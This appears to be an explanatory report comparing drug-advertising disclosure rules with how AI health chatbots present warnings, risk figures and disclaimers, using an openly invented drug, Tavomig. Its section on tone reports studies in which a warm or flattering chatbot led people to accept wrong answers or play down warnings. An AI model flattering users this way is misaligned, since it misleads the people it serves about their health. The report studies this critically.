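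| Text that is easy to read | Normal type, visible without a click | Normal type for any words on screen |
| Nothing that interferes | No empty reassurance or distracting pictures beside the warning | No music or joking during the warning |

The second standard is particularly useful for typed answers. A chatbot might explain in its own friendly words how Tavomig relieves pain, then copy a sentence from the labelling about "cerebrovascular or peripheral vascular syndromes". The warning would be accurate and in normal type, but much harder to understand than the explanation of the benefit. A developer could catch this by checking each part's reading level separately.

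The standards don't settle where in the answer a warning should go. Hoy recommends presenting risks before benefits. Her study didn't compare versions of the website, so it can't show how well this works, but there is a practical reason to do it in some answers. Someone who asks how many tablets to take may stop reading once they see the number and miss a later warning that people with heart disease must not take the drug, so the chatbot should give that warning before the dose.

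The order matters less when someone is only curious about what a drug treats. A chatbot that opened every such answer with a warning about heart attacks would alarm people who don't plan to take the drug. It can instead put the main risk right after the main benefit.

Hoy also suggests pointing out what is unusual about a drug's risks, so that people don't assume they already know them. For Tavomig, a chatbot could write: "You may have taken other painkillers for migraine without any trouble. This one narrows your blood vessels, so it can be dangerous if you have heart disease." Without the first sentence, a reader who has taken other painkillers safely might skip the warning. But the chatbot should do this only for risks that really are unusual, or readers will learn to ignore these comparisons.

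### The warnings in Google's AI Overviews

Google shows AI-generated summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results. In 2026 Gregory reported in the Guardian, a British newspaper, that users first see the medical advice in these summaries without any disclaimer that it may be wrong (*Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*).

Google has said that its summaries include advice on when to consult an expert or check the information. This can be consistent with the Guardian's finding if some warnings appear later or if Google's system classifies some questions as not needing one. But a summary above the search results is meant to save people from reading further, so anyone who stops after the first few lines sees the advice without the disclaimer.

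Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies human-computer interaction at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the Guardian that disclaimers interrupt people's automatic trust and prompt them to "engage more critically". A disclaimer can do this only if people see it, and even then a standard one may not change how much they trust an answer.

The rules for drug commercials are stricter in one respect, because they require the major risks to be in the commercial itself. An AI Overview could similarly put the most important warning in the part that everyone sees. If someone searches for "bad headache what to do", the first lines should include the warning that a sudden, severe headache needs emergency care. Advice about rest and painkillers can come later, along with a list of less urgent causes.

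That warning is about the risks of a treatment, while the disclaimer the Guardian looked for is about the chance that the answer is wrong. A company could display "AI can make mistakes" in large type and still not mention the emergency. The drug rules are a good guide to where to place both messages, but they provide content only for the warning about treatment risks.

### Spoken answers

The Distraction Study suggests that a voice assistant with a screen should show the key words of a warning while speaking them. For example, "Do not take this if you have heart disease" could stay on screen while the assistant says it, and longer if the user hasn't replied. A live transcript would also meet the standard for commercials if it kept pace with the voice.

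The words on screen have to match the spoken warning. If the assistant talks about heart disease while the screen shows a picture of the tablet and its price, the user has to divide their attention. The standard for commercials avoids this by requiring the on-screen text to repeat exact phrases from the spoken warning or give a full transcript of it.

Many people talk to an assistant while they are driving or cooking, and a smart speaker may have no screen. The assistant can then send the warning to the user's phone, but it should still say the most important part aloud, because the user may never open the message. It can also stop after the warning about heart disease and wait for a reply before it mentions the dose, so that the user has time to take in one risk before hearing the next.

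Pace matters too. A user who sets the voice to one and a half times normal speed will hear the warning at that speed. The second standard would allow this, since the risks would be as clear as everything else. A careful developer might still slow the voice down for a life-threatening risk.

### A warm tone as a distraction

A chatbot's manner can have an effect similar to that of the horses or proud parents shown during a drug advertisement's warning. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, such as which country has the most forest per person. A chatbot's answer appeared with each question, and half of the answers were wrong. The chatbot's style was warm for some participants and neutral for others. Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

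When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one. The researchers think people didn't notice this influence. The questions weren't about health, and participants earned only ten pence for each one, so they may have been less careful than they would be about a medicine. But someone who is ill and frightened may find a warm chatbot even more persuasive.

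In the Distraction Study, cheerful pictures made no difference to understanding. The results may differ because that experiment measured whether people understood a true statement about risk, while Yazan and colleagues measured whether people accepted a false answer. A pleasant manner may do little to stop people understanding a warning but still make them less likely to question a mistake, so it could matter more for answer uncertainty than for treatment risk.

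Health chatbots can be warm without weakening a warning. "I'm sorry, that sounds frightening. Please call an ambulance now" is warm, and the instruction is still clear. In "Try not to worry, it's probably just stress, though you could always get it checked," the reassurance contradicts the warning. Flattery can do the same. If a chatbot praises someone for carefully researching a supplement, then mentions that it can damage the liver, the praise suggests that they have already made a good choice.

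A developer could test whether tone changes how people respond to a warning by writing it in a warm style and a neutral style, then asking readers what they would do. Asking only what the warning said might miss the effect.

### Sources and warnings behind a click

Chatbots often link to their sources, which works a little like adequate provision. The answer gives a short version, and readers can follow the link to check it. The link could also help with answer uncertainty, because a reader who opens the source may find that the answer misstates it.

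*The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) reviews earlier research that found people rarely click on sources. It also describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), in which people who clicked on links in a chatbot's answers were more accurate and better at judging when to rely on the chatbot. Some of that difference could arise because people who check sources are probably more careful in other ways too.

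Yazan and colleagues found that some participants checked the chatbot whatever the question, while others never saw a need to. Their decisions depended mostly on what they already thought of chatbots, such as how much they trusted them, and much less on the answer itself. For health questions, the people most likely to believe a wrong answer may therefore also be the least likely to open the page that would correct it.

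Opening other pages isn't guaranteed to help either. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who consulted another AI system tended to be more accurate, while people who used ordinary web search did not. The researchers didn't assign people to sources, so this doesn't prove that a second AI system is the better check. They also cite research on false news in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true.

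An experiment on medical questions by Kim and colleagues (2024), summarised by Yazan and colleagues, is closer to the situation of someone asking about a drug. Participants could use outside sources, and some also had a chatbot. Those with the chatbot checked facts less often and answered less accurately than those without it. Searching the web reduced blind agreement with the chatbot and improved accuracy, but the group without AI was still more accurate. The models available in 2024 made more mistakes than current ones, so the loss of accuracy may be smaller now. People could well be checking even less, since they have less reason to check a chatbot that is usually right.

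A chatbot's design may lead more people to click through to its sources. Degachi and colleagues asked 57 people to search for health information with one of two chatbot personas, which differed in warmth and formality. They concluded that changing the persona was a promising way to influence how often people used the source pages. The persona's effect on checking also depended on people's health literacy, meaning their ability to find and understand health information, so developers shouldn't assume that one persona will make everybody more careful. The study was small, and its findings should be tested in larger ones.

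Links may also make an answer look better supported than it is. Degachi and colleagues cite several studies in which merely adding an explanation to an AI system's output increased blind trust in it. A row of links to medical journals could have the same effect on someone who doesn't open them.

Developers can reduce the need to click by putting the crucial part of the source in the answer. For Tavomig, the chatbot could write that, according to the FDA-approved labelling, people with heart disease should not take it, and link to the relevant section. The link can lead to the full list of side effects, trial details and rarer interactions, but anything that should change whether the person takes a tablet today belongs in the answer.

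AI companies can also measure how well this division works by counting how many people open each link. If only three readers in a hundred opened a page called "Important safety information", the company would know that the other 97 had seen only the warnings in the answer, and it could move the most serious warnings from the page into the answer.

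## Giving benefits and harms as numbers

People can read a warning carefully and still not know how big the risk is. If a chatbot says that dizziness is "common" with Tavomig, the invented migraine drug, one reader may take that to mean one person in ten and another more than half. Giving a number can prevent this confusion, but some numbers are as misleading as the word "common".

### Absolute and relative risk

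The FDA's *Presenting Quantitative Efficacy and Risk Information in Direct-to-Consumer (DTC) Promotional Labeling* (2023), which advises companies on using numbers in advertisements, gives the example of a drug that reduces strokes from 2 in every 100 people to 1 in 100. The relative risk reduction is 50%, since 1 is half of 2, and the absolute risk reduction is one percentage point (2% minus 1%). Doctors have to treat 100 patients to prevent one stroke. Of the other 99 patients, one has a stroke despite the drug and 98 would not have had one even without it.

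"Halves the risk of stroke" and "prevents one stroke for every 100 people treated" can describe the same result, but the first makes the benefit sound much larger. It is a relative figure, which leaves out the starting risk. A drug that cut strokes from 2 in 100 people to 1 in 100 would halve the risk, but so would one that cut them from 40 in 100 to 20 in 100, and that drug would help 20 times as many people. In NPR's *How Well Does A Drug Work?* (2014), Steven Woloshin, a doctor and researcher at Dartmouth, compared this to a shop sale. People might travel a long way for 50% off an expensive television, but not for the same discount on chewing gum.

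An advertiser can also mix the two kinds of figure. Suppose the stroke drug causes serious bleeding in 1 in 100 people who take it. "Cuts strokes by 50%, with serious bleeding in 1%" makes the benefit look far larger than the harm, although the drug causes one serious bleed for every stroke it prevents.

Schwartz and Woloshin (2013), in *The Drug Facts Box*, quote an advertisement claiming that Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, "cuts the risk of stroke by nearly half". That figure is misleading without the underlying risks, which over four years were 2.8% without Lipitor and 1.5% with it, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. Most advertisements give no numbers at all. Only 13% of the magazine advertisements in an earlier study by the same researchers had any data on benefit, and Adams found numbers in just 15 of the 1,307 risk facts in online banners.

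Press releases can have the same fault. The maker of lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug, announced that the drug had reduced clinical decline by 27%. Wang and colleagues point out that this was a difference of 0.45 points, and that the announcement didn't mention that the scale has 18 points.

### How the format changes decisions

*The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments on how people respond to benefits given in relative or absolute terms. In one, 57% of patients said they would choose a medicine when they saw its benefit in relative terms, but only 15% did when they saw it in absolute terms. When patients got the starting risk and the relative reduction, only 28% correctly identified the absolute benefit, so giving readers both figures and leaving them to do the arithmetic isn't enough. Another study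 found that the format also affects doctors, 94% of whom agreed that a drug was effective after reading a relative reduction in deaths, compared with 68% after reading the absolute reduction.

In March 2019, Farmer and colleagues tested two versions of a real BBC news story about a study linking mushrooms to a lower risk of mild cognitive impairment. One version reported a 50% lower risk, and the other reported a fall from 19 in 100 to 9 in 100. Afterwards, 1,093 readers answered a survey. Those who had seen only the 50% figure had to guess the absolute risks, and their guesses for the higher risk were off by an average of 16 percentage points. Readers who had seen the 19 in 100 figure and only had to remember it were off by an average of less than 6.

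The median guesses were close to the truth, but that doesn't help an individual who guesses badly. Readers found the absolute version just as interesting and easy to understand, which weakens the usual excuse for relative figures. About 80% of these readers had a degree, though, and all had chosen to click on a survey at the end of the article.

### The drug facts box

Schwartz and Woloshin designed the drug facts box to put the absolute figures for benefits and harms on one page. Its main feature is a table with a column for people who took the drug, a column for people who took a placebo, and a row for each outcome.

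For the sleeping pill Lunesta, the first benefit row shows the time it takes to fall asleep, which was 30 minutes with the drug and 45 minutes with a sugar pill. The next row shows the time spent asleep, which was 37 minutes longer with the drug. Woloshin told NPR that some people might think this is worth taking a pill for and others might not, and that the box lets them decide.

The rows below cover side effects in the same way. The box for Abilify, as an extra treatment for depression, shows how useful this can be. An additional 11% of patients had a clinically important improvement compared with a placebo, while an additional 21% developed akathisia, a severe restlessness that makes it hard to keep still. The consumer advertisement put akathisia in a list with headache and nausea and gave no figure for the benefit. Below the common effects, the box also warns about rare, life-threatening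 ones. (Listing minor effects beside major ones can still make a drug seem milder, even in a facts box.)

A box can also show that a drug doesn't seem to work. According to the box for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that its maker withdrew in 2024, the drug's two main trials, taken together, showed no meaningful difference from a placebo in memory, reasoning or functioning.

### Testing the box

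When Schwartz and Woloshin first proposed the box, the FDA doubted that consumers would understand the data. In an early study of 203 people, 97% could read percentages correctly from the table. Another 274 people saw a harder table, with nine rows about tamoxifen for preventing breast cancer, and on average answered four out of five questions correctly.

In 2009, Schwartz, Woloshin and their colleague Welch published two randomised trials of the facts box. According to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health website, participants were 35 to 70 years old and answered questions by post. One group received advertisements with the usual brief summary, and the other received ones with a facts box.

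In the first trial, 231 participants chose between two heartburn drugs, one clearly more effective than the other. Of those shown the boxes, 68% chose the better drug, compared with 31% of those shown the standard advertisements. The second trial had 219 participants and used a statin and the blood thinner Plavix, as KFF Health News' *Study Researches Ways of Getting Drug Information to Consumers* reports. Dartmouth Medicine, the medical school's magazine, adds that 72% of people with the boxes correctly identified how much one of the drugs reduced the risk of a heart attack. Among those without the boxes, 9% did, and 65% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

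These differences are large, but they don't show that a table is the best format, because the standard advertisements lacked the numbers. *Risk communication in tables versus text*, a later trial, notes that most studies of fact boxes had this problem, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the table from the effect of its contents. The evidence was also limited for a long time. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* reports that a German guideline could include only two small trials and made no clear recommendation. The uncertainty about tables matters less for a chatbot, which can put the same numbers in a sentence if a table doesn't suit the conversation.

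In 2011, Woloshin and Schwartz reported a trial with 2,944 people in which percentages alone worked as well as, and sometimes better than, percentages combined with frequencies such as "5 in 100". The FDA then tested simple boxes on 5,067 people with heartburn and found that percentages and frequencies together improved knowledge the most. Adding verbal summaries or calculating the difference for the reader seemed unnecessary. The two results conflict on whether to give both formats, but either format works better than words alone.

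A second 2011 trial, also with 2,944 people, added short explanations, including one that a drug can lower cholesterol without having been shown to prevent heart attacks. Among people given this explanation, 71% chose the cholesterol drug that had reduced heart attacks over one that had only lowered cholesterol, compared with 59% of those not given it. A percentage can be correct and still measure something that patients don't care about, so a chatbot should say what the number measures.

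### Why the FDA didn't require the box

The FDA's expert committee on risk communication recommended that the agency consider the box, and Congress did the same in the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The agency replied that it needed three to five more years to study the evidence. By 2014, Schwartz and Woloshin thought adoption was unlikely and had started a company to make the boxes themselves. That gave them a financial interest in arguing for the boxes, but it doesn't account for the trial results.

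The law also allowed the FDA to wait. It requires advertisements to include information about a drug's "effectiveness", which most people would take to mean how well the drug works. Schwartz and Woloshin explain that the FDA interprets the word to mean what the drug is *for*, so an advertisement can comply without any data on benefit.

Caution about some numbers is reasonable. In labelling guidance, the FDA argued that changes on a depression scale depend on the patients and clinics in the trial and may not carry over to ordinary practice. But leaving out the result doesn't solve this problem. A patient who reads only that a drug "treats depression" will probably imagine a larger benefit than the three extra points on a 60-point scale found in the Abilify trials.

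The 2023 guidance doesn't require numbers either. It isn't binding, and it applies only to companies that choose to give numbers. Under the guidance, a company that reports that 68% of patients improved on a diabetes drug should also report that 33% improved on the comparison treatment. Companies should give absolute frequencies or percentages, and if they also give a relative figure, the absolute ones should appear right beside it with equal prominence. For the stroke drug, "reduced the risk of stroke by 50%" should appear with the stroke rates of 1% and 2%.

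The guidance also recommends using the same format throughout and the same denominator for every frequency, because "1 in 25" and "3 in 100" are hard to compare. Companies should round to whole numbers unless rounding would hide a difference or turn a small risk into zero. They shouldn't write that "only 2%" of patients were hospitalized for bleeding, since "only" suggests the bleeding doesn't matter. Graphs should show the full scale, and a picture showing the people affected should also show everyone else in the study.

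All of this would work equally well as instructions for a chatbot. In April 2024 the FDA announced another study of numerical claims in drug advertisements, according to AgencyIQ's *FDA makes significant qualitative changes in its final guidance on quantitative information*.

### Three later experiments

In *Consumer Perceptions of Safety Information in Direct-to-Consumer Print Advertisements for Alzheimer Drugs*, Markell, Odouard and colleagues (2024) showed each of 1,007 US adults one of four advertisements for an invented drug called Altana. They based its benefits and risks on published data for lecanemab, which can cause severe brain swelling and bleeding. Each advertisement described the drug in either words or numbers, and either included the severe side effects or left them out. Participants then rated the drug from 1 to 5.

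| Average rating | Words, common effects only | Words, with severe effects | Numbers, common effects only | Numbers, with severe effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How effective | 3.05 | 2.77 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| How risky | 2.90 | 3.38 | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| Likely to ask a doctor | 3.21 | 2.69 | 2.35 | 2.22 |
| Likely to use or recommend | 2.93 | 2.49 | 2.19 | 2.14 |

In one survey, replacing words with numbers made the drug seem less effective, which is probably a more accurate view of a small benefit. Mentioning severe side effects clearly changed people's opinions when the advertisement used words. When it used numbers, mentioning them made no clear difference in the main analysis, but made the drug seem riskier in a secondary analysis. The survey didn't test whether people understood the figures, and its completion rate was only 16%.

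In *Public Understanding of Risk and Benefit of Mifepristone*, Krishnamurti, White and colleagues (2025) mainly studied comprehension of information about mifepristone, a drug used for abortion and for managing miscarriage. The FDA has proposed a one-page leaflet for every prescription drug, but the leaflet wouldn't have to describe benefits or quantify benefits and risks. The researchers gave each of 311 female participants the FDA's version, the same page with numbers added, or the manufacturer's longer leaflet.

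People given the leaflet with added numbers answered an average of 6.34 of seven questions correctly, compared with 5.40 for the FDA's version and 5.50 for the manufacturer's. All three leaflets contained the information the questions covered, so the numbers seem to have helped people understand the rest of the page. Participants found the leaflet with numbers as readable as the FDA's version. They were paid volunteers making an imaginary decision, so they may have read more calmly than someone who needs the drug.

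The numbers also raised people's ratings of mifepristone's effectiveness (from 4.00 to 4.70 out of 5) and its safety (from 3.72 to 4.08). In the Alzheimer's survey, numbers made people think less of the drug. These two results suggest that whether numbers put patients off a drug depends on what the numbers are.

Extra words can be less helpful. In *Effects of additional context information in prescription drug information sheets on comprehension*, Kelly, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2022) tested leaflets for an invented arthritis drug on 1,119 adults with rheumatoid arthritis or related conditions. Some leaflets explained why a warning mattered. For instance, they told patients to call a doctor about swollen lymph nodes or night sweats, then added that the patient might have a higher chance of lymph node cancer. None of the additions gave a rate.

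People who got the explanations understood less about the side effects, but were just as confident that they understood the leaflet. This effect appeared in a layout like the label on nonprescription medicines, but not in one with text in rounded boxes. It also appeared in mailed copies but not online, so the experiment, run in 2012 and 2013, is weak evidence that explanations reduce understanding on a screen. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that another sentence of explanation will help, or rely on users to say when they are confused.

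### A facts box for one person

A chatbot could build a facts box whenever someone asks whether a drug is worth taking. For Tavomig, it might look like this (the side-effect rates are as imaginary as the drug):

| Out of 100 people treating a migraine attack | Tavomig | Dummy tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Free of pain after two hours | 50 | 20 |
| Dizzy | 12 | 4 |
| Unusually tired | 10 | 5 |
| Heart attack | Rare, no reliable figure | No reliable figure |

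Below the table, the chatbot could state the main result in plain words: "For every 100 people who take this drug, about 30 are free of pain who wouldn't have been with a dummy tablet, and about 8 get dizzy because of it." It should also repeat who must not take the drug, because the average risk of a heart attack doesn't apply to someone with heart disease.

A printed box gives everyone the same figures, but a chatbot can adjust them to the user's starting risk. Suppose the stroke drug halves everyone's risk. A risk of 2 in 100 then falls by one percentage point, while a risk that is 10 in 100 because of an earlier stroke falls by five. The relative figure is useful for this calculation, even though it's a poor one to show the user. But the trial may not have included people like the user, so the drug may not halve their risk. The chatbot also needs a sound estimate of the user's starting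 risk, and shouldn't invent one from a few details in the conversation.

An AI system would often have to look beyond a drug's approved label for figures on benefits and harms. Schwartz and Woloshin found that Abilify's label listed the drug as superior to a placebo for depression but didn't give the size of the difference. The FDA's own reviews always include the main trial data on both benefits and harms. These reviews are public, but they typically run to hundreds of pages and are badly organised, so the researchers wanted someone to summarise them. An AI system can search a document of that length in moments, but it would still need rules about which trials and outcomes to use. The researchers' handbook for writing drug facts boxes, which they tested with seven FDA reviewers in 2007, would be a good place to start.

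### Do chatbots give absolute risks?

Older models rarely gave people this kind of information without careful prompting. For *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI using a cross-sectional study* (2025), Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues asked 300 people to use a chatbot to learn about breast or prostate cancer screening. The models were GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Large, all from 2024 or earlier. Raters scored the answers on two scales that give points for features such as stating benefits and harms in figures and explaining clearly how good the evidence is. The answers earned 17% of the available points on one scale and 13% on the other.

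The typical question was seven words long. Some participants first saw a reminder to ask about their options, the advantages and risks of each, and how likely these were. The answers they received were moderately better but still poor. Even when the researchers wrote expert questions, ChatGPT and Gemini scored below 50%. The scoring was harsh in some ways, because many participants asked about screening in general and one scale gives points for suitable graphics. But most people ask short, general questions, so the developer should instruct the system to include the numbers instead of expecting users to request them.

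*Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025) tested how chatbots answer when a patient asks what a word like "rare" or "common" means. In March 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave no number in 31% of its answers and ChatGPT-4o gave none in 94%, with Gemini 2.0 and Grok 2.0 in between. The chatbots were more likely to leave out the number when the question sounded anxious or the condition was serious, which is when a patient may need it most.

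When the researchers insisted on a number, the chatbots' average for "common" was 36%. In European guidance on side effects, the word means between 1% and 10%. A patient who asked one of these chatbots to explain a European leaflet could have come away thinking a side effect was several times more common than it is.

Newer models also have trouble turning numbers into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, sets of simulated predictions and asked them to choose from seven phrases between "exceptionally unlikely" and "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same data again, but they didn't reliably choose a stronger phrase when the probability was higher. Telling them the probability directly didn't fix this. Most of the nine were small, and the scoring also penalised models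 for not using all seven phrases, so the result may not reflect the best chatbots. The result still suggests showing users the original number alongside any words, as a precaution.

There is less evidence about whether chatbots' risk figures are right. In 2024, Sametinger and colleagues found high accuracy in answers about cancer drugs, but they assessed statements of every kind and didn't report separately on numerical risks. None of these studies shows how often the newest chatbots give absolute drug risks unprompted, or how often those figures match the trials. Developers could check both fairly easily for drugs that already have a facts box.

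### When a precise number is wrong

Readers can't tell an invented figure of 12% from one from a trial, so they may assume that somebody measured it and use it to choose between two drugs. One view is that a chatbot unsure of the rate should therefore say only that the side effect is common, because that word doesn't imply a precise measurement.

Readers turn vague words about risk into numbers. Jackson and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies in which people took "common" to mean 59% on average, and "rare" to mean 10%. The European definition of "rare" is at most 0.1%, one-hundredth of that estimate. If the true rate of a side effect is 5% and a chatbot wrongly says 15%, its reader is closer to the truth than someone who read "common" and imagined 59%.

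The objection is much stronger for rare and serious harms. If a drug kills 1 patient in 1,000 and a chatbot gives the risk as 1 in 100,000, the reader may dismiss a danger that the word "rare" would have made them consider. A model that writes figures from memory could easily make this mistake, and the reader would have no reason to suspect it.

A chatbot should give a precise risk only when it has found the figure in a source it can name, such as a trial report or an FDA review. It should also say who was in the study and how long the study lasted. A separate program can check that the numbers in the answer match those in the source. If the chatbot has only a rough estimate, "roughly 1 in 10" is better than "9.7%". If it has no reliable figure, it should say so, as in the last row of the Tavomig table. Wang and colleagues report that stating statistical uncertainty may slightly reduce people's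 trust in a number without reducing their trust in its source, and suggest that visible gaps in a table could make the source more credible.

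## Telling users that the answer may be wrong

A chatbot can copy a figure correctly from a trial report and still give an answer that is wrong for the person reading it. Drug-advertising law offers no model for warning people about this, because it relies on approved labelling and AI answers have no equivalent. A commercial for a blood thinner has to warn about bleeding, but it doesn't have to say that the warning itself may be wrong. Even if a chatbot quotes the labelling accurately, no regulator has checked that it picked the right drug, interpreted the question correctly or accounted for the user's kidney disease.

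Companies also have no single error rate to print. *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information* covers 24 answers about sudden inflammation of the pancreas from each of five models. GPT-5.4 Thinking made no factual errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 each made errors in one answer, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview in five and DeepSeek-V3.2 in nine. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* covers advice about straightening teeth. Raters had safety concerns about six of ChatGPT's 40 answers, eight of Claude's, 17 of Copilot's and 25 of Gemini's. The two studies used different standards, so their rates aren't comparable, but Gemini was among the better models in one and the worst in the other. Users who see "AI can make mistakes" under both kinds of answer don't learn about this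 difference.

### Disclaimers and stated confidence

A general disclaimer, such as "I am not a doctor" or "AI can make mistakes", applies to every answer, so it can't help users pick out the wrong ones. A statement of how confident the chatbot is changes with the answer. For example, a chatbot might say it is sure that two medicines interact but unsure whether the effect matters at the user's dose, so the user knows what to ask a pharmacist.

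Advice to see a doctor doesn't necessarily express doubt about an answer, though it is often mistaken for a disclaimer. For example, someone with a broken wrist should clearly see a doctor.

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives medical answers a score out of 5 for how they handle uncertainty. An answer that only hedges with a phrase like "please consult a doctor" gets a 2. One that names the source of the doubt, such as the lack of a chest X-ray, gets a 3. To get a 5, an answer must separate what is established from what is probable, possible or unresolved, explain the important reasons for doubt and, where relevant, suggest a sensible way to reduce it. It has not yet been shown that patients make better decisions after reading answers that score 5.

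### The fall in disclaimers

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) counted how often models included a disclaimer. They collected 500 medical questions that people commonly search for online, 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medication safety, mental health, and test results. Between 27 February and 12 April 2025, they asked each of 17 language models every question three times. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer if it said that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice.

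Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the model released in 2022, 12.4% from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models. Two of the four 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, never included one.

The researchers also gave models that can read images 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions, and asked what each meant. They report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. The second figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models from 2025, included disclaimers with 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. A simple average across the four models would be about 10%, so the fall would be much smaller than reported.

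The result for medical questions is less shaky, but the 26.3% starting point comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model included disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health, and without those questions its rate would have been about 13%. The researchers' trend line, which falls by 8.1 percentage points a year, is based on only four yearly averages. Those averages also depend heavily on which models were tested. Among the 2024 models, Gemini 1.5 Flash included disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 2.5%.

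Disclaimers were already rare in answers to questions about medicines, the questions closest to drug advertising. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 0.3% of those answers, and the 2023 models never did.

Sharma and colleagues also didn't count sentences like "I suggest you consult your physician" as disclaimers, because these don't state the model's limits. That definition is reasonable, but an answer with no disclaimer could still have advised the user to see a doctor. And because the researchers accessed the models through the interface for software developers, they couldn't count warnings that an app displays outside the answer, such as ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes.

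The more accurate a model was at reading the medical images, the less often it included a disclaimer (a correlation of −0.64). The researchers consider this a safety concern, since accurate models still make mistakes and users may trust them too much. Developers may have dropped the disclaimers because more accurate models needed them less. Or accuracy may have risen and disclaimers declined over time for unrelated reasons. The correlation doesn't show which explanation is right, and the researchers didn't measure accuracy on the written questions.

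### Audits of newer models

A few months later, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) counted referrals as well as disclaimers in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. They took 227 real messages that patients had sent to online doctors about undiagnosed symptoms, and in July 2025 gave them to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Of the 908 answers, 97% indicated that the user should consult a medical professional. Grok 3, which gave no disclaimers in the earlier study, gave a clear or urgent referral in 89% of its answers.

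The two studies are compatible because they counted different things and used different questions. People with undiagnosed symptoms are also especially likely to need a doctor. All four models gave stronger referrals when the symptoms were more urgent. But for three of them, the usual response to a low-urgency message was still to recommend seeing a doctor, even though the human raters thought online advice was enough at first.

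The largest audit of 2026 models covers mental health. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 case descriptions, each in three versions, in the words of a clinician, a relative and the person affected. They collected 35,055 answers from 41 models, a few of them older. An AI judge found that 85% of the answers recommended consulting a professional and 11% included a disclaimer. The referral figure may be too high, because in a sample that people also checked, they found referrals in 74% of answers and the judge found them in 85%.

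The table shows rates for some of the models when the user described their own problem.

| Model | Recommended a professional | Included a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93% | 1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 40% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 99% | 91% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 100% | 51% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 100% | 4% |

Disclaimers haven't disappeared, at least for mental health questions. Grok's answers include them again, and Qwen models range from almost never including them to almost always doing so. Flathers and colleagues found no clear pattern by company or generation. Questions about medication drew the most disclaimers (21%), the reverse of the earlier finding, though these were all psychiatric cases.

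A referral that appears in 99% of answers is nearly as uninformative as a fixed disclaimer. It may still be good advice for someone with a serious mental illness, but it doesn't help them tell which of the chatbot's statements to doubt.

### How much people trust AI medical advice

People need some help recognizing that an AI answer may be wrong. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants couldn't tell AI answers from doctors' answers. They rated even low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers for validity, trustworthiness and completeness. The models are now old, but better models don't help people spot errors.

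Labelling the source affects trust, but only moderately. In July 2025, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg's *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* study showed 1,502 US adults health advice attributed to a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. People found the human nurse's advice more credible, but generally thought the AI sources were competent too.

Whether the advice matched common sense affected people's belief in it about as much as who gave it. In a scenario about chest discomfort, some participants read advice to go to the emergency room, while others read that a heart attack was unlikely and the patient should treat acid reflux. The researchers wrote both versions to be accurate, but people believed the intuitive one more, and the gap was wider than in a low-risk scenario about diet. If people judge advice this way, a general disclaimer may mostly give them a reason to dismiss surprising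 advice, whether or not it is wrong. This is a guess, because the experiment didn't include disclaimers.

### What disclaimers do to users

In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested a disclaimer on 508 adults in Germany in October 2023. Participants imagined that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles, then read a conversation with a fictional chatbot. Half of them first saw a warning that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality.

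The warning had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. People's existing attitude to chatbots mattered far more. Of all participants, 55% failed a check on whether they remembered being told about the data sources. Excluding them left the results much the same, so inattention can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suspect the warning was too generic.

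The information about sunscreen was correct, so a disclaimer that made people distrust it would not have helped them. The disclaimer hardly changed people's opinions, but the experiment can't show whether it would have protected them from a mistake.

In a second experiment, with 1,059 people, the same team compared ChatAI with a human scientist who gave the same information, rather than testing disclaimers again. People rated the scientist's trustworthiness at 5.64 out of 7 and the chatbot's at 5.11. Knowing that the information came from a chatbot made a bigger difference than the warning had.

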